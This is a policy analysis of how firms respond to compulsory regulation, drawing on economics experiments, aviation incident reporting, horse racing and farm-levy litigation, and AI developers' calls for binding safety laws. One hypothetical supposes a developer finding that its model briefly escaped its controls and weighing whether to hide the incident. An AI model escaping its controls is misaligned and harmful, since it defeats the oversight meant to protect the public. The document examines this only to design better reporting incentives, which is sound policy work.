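A regulator neither receives a company's money nor profits from its effort. *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2018) came closer to this situation by adding a third person to the game. This person received a fixed $5 and decided whether to impose the minimum of 10, while the principal made no decision and received whatever the agent gave. The subjects were students at the University of Massachusetts, and each agent chose one gift to give if the minimum was imposed and another if it was not.

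| Who could impose the minimum | Average gift with the minimum | Average gift without it | Agents who gave less under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 17.5 | 21.2 | 16 of 38 |
| A neutral third person | 18.0 | 12.9 | 2 of 53 |

Almost nobody held back when the order came from a neutral person. Agents gave nearly the same amount under control in both versions, but differed in what they gave when nobody controlled them. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents were rewarding a principal who chose to trust them, rather than punishing one who didn't. Agents' scores on a questionnaire about how much they valued autonomy did not predict who gave less under control, so loss of freedom alone probably doesn't explain the reaction.

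With only 91 agents across the two versions, the exact shares are uncertain. If the result holds for companies, a neutral agency could impose a minimum with little loss of goodwill, but it would also gain little goodwill by not imposing one. It is harder to predict how a company would respond to a self-regulatory organisation run by its competitors. The competitors gain from the company's safety work, as the principal gains from the agent's gift, so the company may read their demands as distrust. But the competitors must obey the same rules, and in at least one experiment the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

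### Binding oneself on condition that others are bound

A member of a shared programme accepts a rule that also restrains its competitors. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied whether people would volunteer for such a rule. They put students at the University of Amsterdam in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put any number into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every player, including those who had contributed nothing.

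Before contributing, players could volunteer for an organisation that required its members to contribute all 20 points. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation formed only if all of them then agreed. They shared its running cost of 2 points. Players who had not volunteered remained free to keep their points.

If three players formed an organisation and the fourth contributed nothing, each member earned about 23.3 points and the outsider earned 44. Without an organisation, four selfish players would earn 20 each, so the three members would gain by going ahead, as the small coalition does in the participation game. Yet groups of three volunteers went ahead only 23% of the time. When all four volunteered, each stood to earn 31.5 points. These groups went ahead 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds.

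In another version, each point in the pot returned 0.65 to every player, so even two members could gain. The results were similar. Volunteers approved 91% of organisations that included everyone, but only 37% of those with three members and 38% of those with two.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness. The players may also have been bargaining, since refusing in one round could push the player who had stayed out to volunteer in the next. Either motive would make willing companies want hold-outs to be included. When Anthropic weakened a safety promise in 2026, it likewise complained that competitors were not bound. A mandate can therefore get firms to cooperate that would have refused if a competitor could benefit without contributing.

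Organisations also raised contributions. In the version with the lower return, players contributed 10.6 points on average, against 5.0 in groups that could not form an organisation. With the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could have been due to chance. Failed negotiations may have reduced contributions. In the higher-return version, players who had not managed to form an organisation contributed 8.5 points on average, less than those who had never had the option.

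Nobody in this experiment had to join against their will. The computer also took each member's full contribution automatically, so a reluctant member could not contribute less. The results are good evidence about why firms might ask for a common rule, but little evidence about how a firm behaves after others force it to join.

### Choosing the rule or having it imposed

Groups that vote for a strict rule often obey it better than groups that have one imposed, but this may be because cooperative people vote for strict rules. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to separate the effect of voting from the effect of who votes for the rule. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After ten rounds in groups of four, with partners changing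 at random, the subjects voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner.

The computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes or to ignore them and choose for the group. Players learned who had made the choice and whether the fine was in force, and then played ten more rounds. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the group or the computer had chosen it. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had.

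Part of this effect may come from what players learn about each other from a vote. A player who learns that a majority chose the fine has reason to expect the next partner to cooperate, and can cooperate with less fear of being exploited. Players don't get this information when the fine is imposed. AI companies usually know one another's positions from years of lobbying, so they might learn less from a formal vote than the students did.

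A company on the losing side of an eleven-to-one vote may also feel that it had no real say. And if companies get more say, they can use it to weaken or delay the rule, as power companies may have done with their votes on the cold-weather standard. A government could let companies vote on how testers run a test but decide for itself what risks the test must cover.

### Moving towards groups that punish

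People's first impressions of a strict rule may change. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 students choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Both groups had a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. In one group, members could also spend money to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished.

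Only about a third of the players chose the group with punishment at first. By the end, more than 90% had moved there and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the group without punishment had fallen close to zero. Players could see what people in both groups earned, and the free riders had almost no one left to exploit.

AI developers that hold out might not change their minds as the students did. As Kosfeld and colleagues point out, players in this kind of experiment can't free ride on a group they haven't joined, because each group has its own pot. A developer can free ride on a safety programme from outside, so it might watch the programme succeed for years and still have no reason to join. The students' change of mind is better evidence about firms already in a compulsory programme, which may dislike it less once they have seen it restrain the others.

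### Evidence from regulated businesses

Studies of real businesses are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but the people in them have much more at stake. In *Regulation and Compliance Motivations* (2005), the political scientist Peter May compared mandatory and voluntary approaches to preventing water pollution at marine facilities such as boatyards. Operators had stronger motives to act under the mandatory approach. They feared penalties but also felt a duty to comply, so compulsion had evidently not destroyed their sense of obligation. May relied on operators' own accounts, and the facilities under the two approaches could have differed in other ways.

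How inspectors treat people also affects compliance. In the early 1990s, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite followed Australian nursing homes, which all had to accept government inspection. Over the next two years, compliance improved at homes whose inspectors disapproved of violations but treated managers with respect. It fell where inspectors treated managers as bad people, and fell less sharply where they tolerated violations. All the homes faced the same compulsion, so compulsion does not explain the difference. A government can keep a programme compulsory and still train its inspectors to be strict and polite.

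Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were especially unlikely to keep it. A regulator that wants a company to do more than the minimum may therefore get better results by inspecting often and rarely threatening punishment, though this is less likely to work on companies with the worst records.

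### From students to companies

No published study has tested whether AI developers cooperate less when a government compels them, and none of the research above involved companies like them. A student who feels insulted can immediately give less money without answering to anyone, but a chief executive who wanted to defy a regulator for the same reason would have to explain the cost to directors, lawyers and shareholders. Money and legal risk probably matter much more than hurt feelings when a company decides whether to join, pay the levy and submit a model for testing.

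Companies, unlike students, can also spend years paying lobbyists to change the rule or lawyers to challenge it. None of these experiments allowed the agent to abolish the minimum, so they may exaggerate emotional resistance and miss organised resistance altogether.

But people carry out a company's decisions, and they have some freedom in how they do it. The agents in the control experiments could not give less than the minimum, but they could withhold what they would have given beyond it. In an AI safety programme, the minimum might be a set of tests, which inspectors can easily check. The extra might be an engineer's remark that a model passed but behaved strangely in a way no test measured. An engineer who resents the programme can keep quiet about this without breaking any rule, and the regulator and the engineer's own employer may never find out.

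The flat-fee experiment may even resemble the engineer's situation more closely than the versions with real money. An engineer who stays silent out of resentment still earns the same salary, while speaking up may delay a product or embarrass a colleague.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that compulsion itself makes companies do less safety work overall. A fair minimum imposed by a neutral body usually gains more cooperation than it loses, at least where someone can check the result. The case for compulsion is weaker when the goal is to get information that people would share only willingly.

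### Honest incident reports

Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same airport and reported it to their company, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

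The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting pilots' mistakes in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

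The American scheme is voluntary for pilots, but Denmark shows that a confidential scheme can also be compulsory. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment and press coverage if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 a law required them to report, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported promptly from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. They filed 980 reports in the first year.

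The danger in Danish airspace can't have risen 65-fold in a year, so most of the increase in reports must have come from greater willingness to report. The law introduced the duty to report and the protection from punishment together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But compulsion clearly didn't stop controllers from reporting candidly once they no longer expected to be punished for it.

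The same trade-off applies to a company. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models briefly escaped its controls and did no visible damage. Reporting this would cost the company $20 million in delays, lawsuits and lost customers. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and a court fines it $100 million, an expected cost of $5 million. A company that considered only money would keep quiet. The government could make reporting the cheaper choice by raising the fine above $400 million, or by using confidentiality and legal protection to cut the cost of reporting below $5 million.

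The figures are invented, but the two approaches affect staff differently. A bigger fine gives the company more reason to report the failures it knows about, but it also gives managers more reason to avoid learning of them. They might stop looking for small failures, or ask engineers not to describe them in writing. Protection for reported failures makes it safer to look for them. It has to exclude deliberate misconduct, or a company could excuse a reckless decision by reporting it promptly.

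Under most AI proposals, the company would send the report, whereas pilots write to NASA themselves. An engineer's account would have to pass through managers and lawyers, who might remove the most embarrassing parts. A programme could also accept confidential reports directly from employees. Rivals could often guess the source anyway, so a legal ban on using the report against the engineer or the company would matter more than anonymity.

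Someone must still be able to act on a report of immediate danger. A body that can't punish anyone will be told more, but it can't stop a model from being used. It could pass urgent cases to a regulator that can, under a rule that lets the regulator use the report to restrict the model but not to fine the company that sent it.

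## How firms have fought compulsory schemes

A company that objects to a compulsory scheme can lobby against the law before it passes or sue afterwards. It can also refuse to pay, leave the market that the law covers, comply in name only, or take over the body that enforces the rules. Opponents have used most of these tactics in American horse racing since December 2020, when Congress gave a private body power over thoroughbred racing nationwide.

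### What the racing law requires

States used to regulate their own horse races, so a drug could be legal at one track and illegal at another across the state line. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act put a private non-profit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping, medication and track safety. The Authority drafts the rules and sends them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which publishes them for comment and must approve them before they take effect. The safety rules began in July 2022 and the doping rules in May 2023, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), a guide to the disputes over the Act by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

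Owners, trainers, vets and jockeys must register with the Authority and accept its rules, which means agreeing to searches and subpoenas. A trainer is responsible for any banned drug in a horse's blood, even if there is no evidence he knew about it. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, describes a vet who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Investigators found them two weeks after the ban began. The vet received a $5,000 fine and could not practise for 14 months. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

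The Act covers only thoroughbred races on which people in other states can bet. A track can avoid it by taking only local bets, but most of the money bet on American races comes from people elsewhere.

### Lobbying before the law

In 2013 members of Congress introduced a bill to put the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency in charge of drug control in horse racing nationwide. Opponents blocked this bill and its successors for seven years simply by keeping them from reaching a vote. Then 30 horses died at Santa Anita Park in California between December 2018 and June 2019, and in March 2020 federal prosecutors charged more than two dozen trainers, vets and drug suppliers over racehorse doping. Churchill Downs, the company that stages the Kentucky Derby, backed a new bill that year. Mitch McConnell, who represented Kentucky and led the Senate majority, got it into a large spending bill that December.

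Lobbying is often the cheapest way to resist, since a trade association can spread the cost over thousands of members. It delayed the racing programme by seven years. When lobbying succeeds completely, there is no programme to study, so any list of existing compulsory schemes leaves out the industries that resisted most successfully.

The lobbying continued after the Act passed. In 2023 Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced a bill to replace the Authority with a body that states would set up by agreement. The National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association, the Authority's most persistent opponent, supported the bill. The horsemen were evidently willing to accept some common rules if the states controlled them.

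### Leaving the market

Texas stayed out of the scheme in a way the Act allowed. Its racing commission held that under state law nobody else could regulate racing there, and Texas tracks did not register. The Authority then barred them from broadcasting their races to other states. They could still hold races, but they lost bets from the rest of the country. This was still the case in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*.

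Louisiana also refused, but it has lost much less. A court order prevents the Authority from enforcing its rules there, and Louisiana tracks still sell their races to bettors elsewhere. The state's attorney general, Liz Murrill, calls the Act "federal overreach" in her office's *Attorney General Liz Murrill applauds court victory for Louisiana horsemen*. The Authority doesn't enforce its rules in West Virginia either. A hold-out that wins an injunction can stay out of the programme and keep its customers, so other opponents have good reason to go to court.

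When a state leaves, the scheme loses that state's fees, and trainers can race a horse there after it fails an inspection elsewhere. An AI developer that left the American market would lose far more than a Texas racetrack did, unless it published its models for anyone to download and already earned little from American customers.

Some of the opposition came from people the Act doesn't yet cover. The U.S. Trotting Association, which represents harness racing, sued alongside Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana. In harness racing, horses of a different breed pull a light cart. The Act allows a state or a breed's governing body to bring other breeds under the Authority, so harness racing had reason to fear that it would be covered next.

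### The lawsuits

The horsemen's association told the Supreme Court that it has about 30,000 members and sued together with Texas, the state's racing commission and several tracks (National HBPA, 2026). Daily Racing Form reported that private groups paid for the case, so it has probably cost most individual trainers very little.

They mainly argue that Congress can't hand government power to a private body unless a government agency stays in charge of that body. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and Louisiana, accepted the argument in November 2022. Under the original Act, the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice.

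Congress fixed this within weeks by giving the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules, using wording from the law on the SEC and the brokers' associations. Three appeals courts have since agreed that the change solved the problem with rulemaking.

Federal appeals courts disagree about the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Authority could not constitutionally investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, and the Eighth, which covers Arkansas, upheld the same powers.

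Both courts ask whether the private body is subordinate to the agency. The Sixth Circuit reasons that the FTC could use its new power to restrict every part of enforcement, for example with a rule against overbroad subpoenas. It says a court should strike down a whole law only if the law can't be applied validly, and that this one can. Judge Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, replies that Congress gave the enforcement powers to the Authority and that an agency can't rewrite a statute by making a rule.

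The FTC can review a fine from scratch, but Duncan considers that too late, because by then the Authority has searched the barn, questioned the trainer and imposed the penalty, which normally applies during the appeal. If the trainer settles, the FTC may never review anything. He compares the arrangement to a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. The comparison fits lawsuits best, because the Authority can ask a court for an injunction and the Act gives the FTC no part in that decision before or after.

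The Supreme Court has so far kept the horse-racing safety programme running without deciding whether it is lawful. In 2024 the Authority asked the Court to suspend the Fifth Circuit's ruling, warning that otherwise "more horses would die and more cheaters would prosper" (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Intervenes on Horse Racing Safety Enforcement*, 2024). The Court agreed that October. It had refused in June 2024 to hear the challenge from the Sixth Circuit, but it reversed that refusal on 30 June 2025 (Supreme Court docket, *No. 23-402*). It set aside all three appeals courts' judgments and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a ruling about telephone subsidies.

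Two courts have reconsidered the Act so far, and both reached the same conclusion as before. The Sixth Circuit upheld it in December 2025, and the Fifth rejected the enforcement powers on 11 June 2026 but then suspended its own ruling. The Eighth had still not decided in July. On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies petitioned the Supreme Court to hear their case (Supreme Court, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The government's August response, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, while the Fifth Circuit thinks the Authority is in charge.

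Courts are still receiving new cases. In October 2026 a Florida horse trainer asked a federal court to throw out his doping penalties, arguing that he had been denied a jury trial and punished by a private regulator (Minsky (2026), in *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*).

In more than five years of litigation, the opponents have won three rulings in the Fifth Circuit, but the rules still apply in most of the country. The suits have cost the Authority legal fees and left trainers unsure whether penalties will stand. They have also improved the scheme, since without them the FTC would probably still have no say over horseshoe rules.

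### Deaths at covered and uncovered tracks

Death rates allow a partial check on the Authority's warning. The Authority reports how many horses die within 72 hours of a race because of it, for every 1,000 starts (one horse running in one race is one start). It compares its own tracks with the rest using figures from the Jockey Club, which keeps the breed's registry:

| Deaths per 1,000 starts | Tracks under the Authority | Other thoroughbred tracks |
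|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 1.76 |

In 2024 a horse was nearly twice as likely to die after a race at an uncovered track as at a covered one. The uncovered tracks had roughly 50,000 starts a year, so their rates work out to about 82 deaths in 2023 and 88 in 2024. Chance could easily explain that small rise, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.90 and 1.76 deaths per 1,000 starts.

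Other differences between the tracks might explain it. The uncovered tracks are concentrated in a few states, and many of their races offer small prizes and attract cheaper horses, which may be older or carry old injuries. Racing surfaces differ too. The national death rate fell from 2.00 in 2009 to 1.25 in 2022, mostly before the Authority had any rules, so part of the improvement at its tracks may have come from changes already under way.

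The Authority's death rate could fall without any horses being saved if trainers moved the riskiest ones to Texas or Louisiana. That would also raise the rate at uncovered tracks and make the rules look more effective than they are. These figures also leave out horses that die in training. A better study would follow the same tracks from several years before July 2022 and adjust for the age and record of each horse. Until someone does that, the figures fit the claim that the rules save horses but can't show how many.

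### Obeying in name only, and taking over from inside

A racehorse trainer can register, sign every form and still cheat. Prosecutors in the 2020 case said trainers had given horses drugs that the states' tests could not detect. One of them, Jason Servis, pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence in 2023. Volkswagen similarly fitted its diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The company saved money for years, then paid more than €30 billion after American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015.

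Token compliance can do a programme more harm than open refusal, because the programme counts a cheat who passes every test as a success. Bettors and regulators know that Texas is outside the Authority's rules and can allow for that.

Companies can also try to control the body that runs a scheme. They have to supply directors, committee members and experts for years, but in return they gain a say over their rivals' rules. The racing Act requires five of the Authority's nine directors to come from outside the industry and keeps anyone with a financial interest in covered horses off the board. The horsemen claimed that competitors were regulating them anyway, but they lost on this point because their only evidence was the directors' and committee members' biographies.

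Egg farmers must fund the American Egg Board, which promotes eggs. Emails published in 2015 showed its staff working against Hampton Creek, a start-up that sold egg-free mayonnaise. The Department of Agriculture later found some of this conduct inappropriate. An AI body run by today's largest developers might be similarly tempted to work against a newcomer that found a safer or cheaper way to build models.

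### Dividing the bill

Churchill Downs supported the racing Act and then sued over its share of the cost. The Authority had used a formula that charged tracks more if they offered more prize money. Suppose two tracks have 10,000 starts each and together owe $2 million, and one offers $90 million in prize money while the other offers $10 million. Each would owe $1 million if the cost were split by starts. If it were split by prize money, the first would owe $1.8 million and the second $200,000.

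In April 2026, a federal court in Kentucky ruled for Churchill Downs, holding that the formula behind its bill of about $2 million was arbitrary. FBT Gibbons reports that the Authority has since moved to charging by starts. Starts probably track the cost of testing and inspecting horses better than purses do, though purses are a better guide to what a track can afford.

The fee rules also give states a grievance. A state can collect fees from its racing industry for the Authority. If it declines, the Authority bills the industry directly and the state may not charge taxes or fees for its own racing programme. A Texas track told the Fifth Circuit that this "puts a gun to the head of Texas", but the court dismissed the claim because the track itself had suffered no injury.

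### Farmers who refused to pay

Farmers have fought compulsory payments further than anyone in racing has. The Department of Agriculture oversees several programmes in which every producer of a crop pays a levy for research and joint advertising. A farmer who thinks his own fruit is better than his neighbour's may not want to pay for advertisements that praise both. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they dislike.

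In Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott (1997), California growers of peaches, plums and nectarines objected to a compulsory levy for advertising. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. The growers already belonged to a compulsory scheme that set standards for their fruit and exempted them from some antitrust law. The majority saw the advertising as part of this economic regulation and noted that the growers could still say whatever they liked.

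Four years later, in United States v. United Foods (2001), a mushroom company won its case after refusing to pay a levy of up to one cent a pound, most of which went on advertising. Mushroom growers had no common rules on production or sales, so advertising was the programme's main purpose. The company wanted customers to think its mushrooms were better than other growers', and the Court held by six votes to three that the government could not make it fund the opposite message.

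The ruling threatened many other farm programmes. Within three years, lower courts had also ruled against levies on beef, pork and milk. Cattle sellers paid $1 a head, some of which funded advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." In Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the beef levy by six votes to three. It treated the advertisements as the government's own speech because Congress had set the general message and the Secretary of Agriculture could reject any word of them. Taxpayers and levy payers have to fund government speech whether they agree with it or not.

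| | Was advertising the main purpose? | Whose message was it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, 1997 | No, it was part of wider regulation | The growers' committees' | Lawful |
| Mushrooms, 2001 | Yes | The industry's | Unlawful |
| Beef, 2005 | Yes | The government's | Lawful |

The mushroom company's levy was small compared with the cost of taking a case to the Supreme Court, so money alone can hardly explain why it persisted. The beef ruling may not have satisfied objectors much either. It makes a programme easier to defend in court if officials have more control over the message, which doesn't help a rancher who dislikes that message.

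In 2000, pig farmers held a referendum on whether to end the pork levy. About 53% of those who took part voted to end it, and the outgoing Secretary of Agriculture announced that he would do so. The main pork producers' association sued, and the next Secretary settled the case and kept the levy. Voting required little of the farmers, but those who had voted to end the levy still had to pay for the body it funded.

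Compulsory dues have a longer history among lawyers, who must belong to the state bar to practise in many American states. In Keller v. State Bar of California (1990), the Supreme Court allowed the bar to spend compulsory dues on regulating lawyers and improving legal services, but not on political causes unrelated to that work. The Court has since become stricter about compulsory payments, and in 2018 it stopped public-sector unions from charging fees to workers who had not joined, so the designers of a new programme would be unwise to rely on the narrow win in the fruit case.

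### Who may punish a firm

Expulsion is a greater threat to a firm than a levy because it can force the firm to close. In 2022 FINRA, the brokers' regulator, ordered that Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage, be expelled, partly because it had raised an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of breaking the order thousands more times and opened a faster proceeding that could have expelled it immediately.

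Alpine sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed. Under FINRA's fast procedure, an expelled firm had to stop trading before the SEC reviewed the decision. The SEC could reverse the expulsion later, but by then the firm would probably have lost all its customers. The court held that this arrangement was likely an unlawful grant of government power and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the case. The court let the proceeding continue and did not rule that FINRA was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

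Consumers' Research, the case that sent the racing lawsuits back to the appeals courts, concerned a private body with much less power. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that helps poor and rural customers get service. A private administrator estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set each company's share. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three in June 2025.

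Duncan lists the facts that persuaded the justices. The FCC appoints the administrator's board and approves its budget. The administrator makes no policy, must follow the FCC's directions and can't put any figure into effect until the FCC has had a chance to change it. The Court also rejected the complaint that Congress had not fixed the size of the levy. The law required the FCC to collect enough to pay for the service, and the majority read this as both a minimum and a maximum.

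FINRA falls between the telephone administrator and the racing Authority. It investigates and punishes firms, but the SEC can also investigate and sue on its own, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw all its powers. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. Duncan stresses these differences but takes no position on whether FINRA is lawful.

### Compulsory membership in Iceland

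European judges have dealt more directly with the duty to join. In the 1980s a Reykjavik taxi driver, Sigurður Sigurjónsson, stopped paying his dues to the local drivers' association and lost his licence. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that the membership rule had no basis in statute, so parliament passed a law requiring membership. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights found that this requirement violated his freedom of association, which includes the right not to join. The court reasoned that the association was private and mainly protected its members' interests, and that the state could make drivers obey the same rules without making them join.

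The European Court of Human Rights has treated public bodies differently from private ones. In 1981 it accepted that Belgian doctors had to belong to their professional council, because the council was a public institution that regulated medicine and the doctors were free to form their own associations. A private body does not get the same treatment just because it is called a levy collector. In 2010 the court ruled for an Icelandic builder who had to pay 0.08% of his turnover to a private industry federation he had not joined, partly because the state did too little to control how the federation spent the money.

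The American grid regulator avoids part of this problem because electricity companies must register and follow its standards but need not become members. An AI programme in Europe could likewise require a developer to submit its models to tests and pay for the tests, without requiring it to join the other developers' association.

### What an American AI programme would need

These cases suggest that, to survive in American courts, a programme for AI developers needs a supervising agency that can reject and rewrite the private body's rules for any policy reason. The racing Act first failed because the FTC lacked this power. The statute should state the power plainly. It should also set out the agency's controls over enforcement rather than leave them to later rules, because the Sixth Circuit was willing to assume that the FTC could create such controls itself and the Fifth was not.

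The agency should also approve subpoenas, searches and lawsuits in advance, or at least be able to stop them. FINRA and the SEC could hardly do this for thousands of examinations a year, but a body with a dozen members might open only a few dozen investigations, and an agency could reasonably review each one. The agency would need staff who understood the technical evidence, though, which partly defeats the purpose of giving the work to a private body that can pay experts more.

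Serious penalties would have to wait for the agency's review. This is a problem for AI because the worst case is a dangerous model already in use, and a private body that had to wait three months to suspend it would be of little help. The safest solution is for the body to recommend an emergency suspension and a government official to order it, much as the FRONTIER Act would have independent verifiers refer urgent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce. Thomas would let his self-regulatory organisation suspend a model itself. Under the reasoning in Alpine, courts might uphold that power for a short pause, but it would be legally risky if it could destroy a company before the agency had reviewed the evidence.

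The Supreme Court counted the FCC's power to appoint the administrator's board in the scheme's favour, but government appointment can also create a legal problem. If Congress creates a corporation and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors, courts may treat the corporation as part of the government. Its directors must then be appointed as the Constitution prescribes for federal officers. The Fifth Circuit found that the racing Authority was private partly because the government had no role in choosing its board. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that this is the wrong test, and that anyone who holds significant federal power should count as an officer whatever the body is called. Congress could avoid the dispute by having the head of the supervising agency appoint the directors, as the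 Constitution allows for lesser officers, and by letting the agency remove them.

The levy should pay for tests, inspections and the exchange of incident reports, which are much less likely to raise free-speech problems than advertising. A compulsory body should not spend members' money on lobbying Congress or on campaigns that tell the public AI is safe. Companies that want to pay for those jointly can use a separate voluntary fund. Safety research is harder to classify, because a paper on catastrophic risk may reach conclusions that some members reject. A court would probably accept such research more readily as part of a wider testing system than as the programme's main purpose.

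Congress wouldn't have to set the rate, but it should limit the levy to what the programme needs and state how the levy is to be divided. The body should publish its reasons for the formula. Churchill Downs won its case over the formula while the rest of the programme continued, which is much better for a regulator than losing its power to investigate.

### Compulsion or its terms

Opponents usually argue whatever a court might accept, so the legal claim may not be their real grievance. Asking what change would probably have ended each dispute helps to identify it.

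| Who objected | What would probably have satisfied them | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill Downs | A different fee formula | Fees |
| Texas and Louisiana | State control of racing | Control |
| The horsemen's association | Repeal, or a body run by the states | Control, and perhaps compulsion |
| The mushroom company | No compulsory advertising | Use of the levy |
| Alpine Securities | Freedom to keep trading | The penalty, argued as a dispute about legal form |
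| The Icelandic taxi driver | A licence without membership | Compulsion itself |

Only the taxi driver's case was clearly about compulsory membership. The mushroom company also objected to compulsion, but its objection was to paying for one particular message. FBT Gibbons judges that much of the racing industry's frustration is less about the Act's existence than about unfair enforcement and the Act's constitutional flaws.

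The horsemen's motives are harder to determine. Their chief executive, Eric Hamelback, says in The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* that they are fighting for constitutional rights. Yet they kept attacking the rulemaking system after Congress had given the FTC the power they had complained it lacked. If they had wanted only a properly supervised regulator, they might have accepted that change and asked for the FTC to have the same control over enforcement. Their support for a body run by the states suggests that they could accept compulsory rules if people closer to them wrote and enforced them.

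## How AI developers have supported and resisted compulsion

Several of the largest AI developers have asked the government to impose binding rules on them, unlike the racehorse trainers and mushroom growers who went to court to escape compulsory schemes. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter limits on advanced AI (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, dismissed Anthropic's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Other large companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have argued against new rules.

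### Who has asked for binding rules

Anthropic has asked for the strongest government powers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a law that would let the government block a dangerous model and fine its developer in proportion to worldwide revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines, by contrast, are fixed regardless of the company's size.

In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators stationed inside companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and a general link between the pace of development and progress on safety. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article,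 quotes his reason for wanting a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It is asking every developer to accept a delay at least four times as long. The students in Kosfeld's experiment behaved similarly when they refused to bind themselves unless everyone else was bound too.

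Anthropic could also gain from such a law. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A law could also help the company avoid a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A developer that fears a ban has good reason to propose a milder alternative.

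Other parts of the proposal would cost Anthropic money. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed every rule. The blogger thezvi quotes both passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. But a company gives up very little by publishing an essay, and Anthropic's conduct when Congress considers a bill with these provisions will be better evidence.

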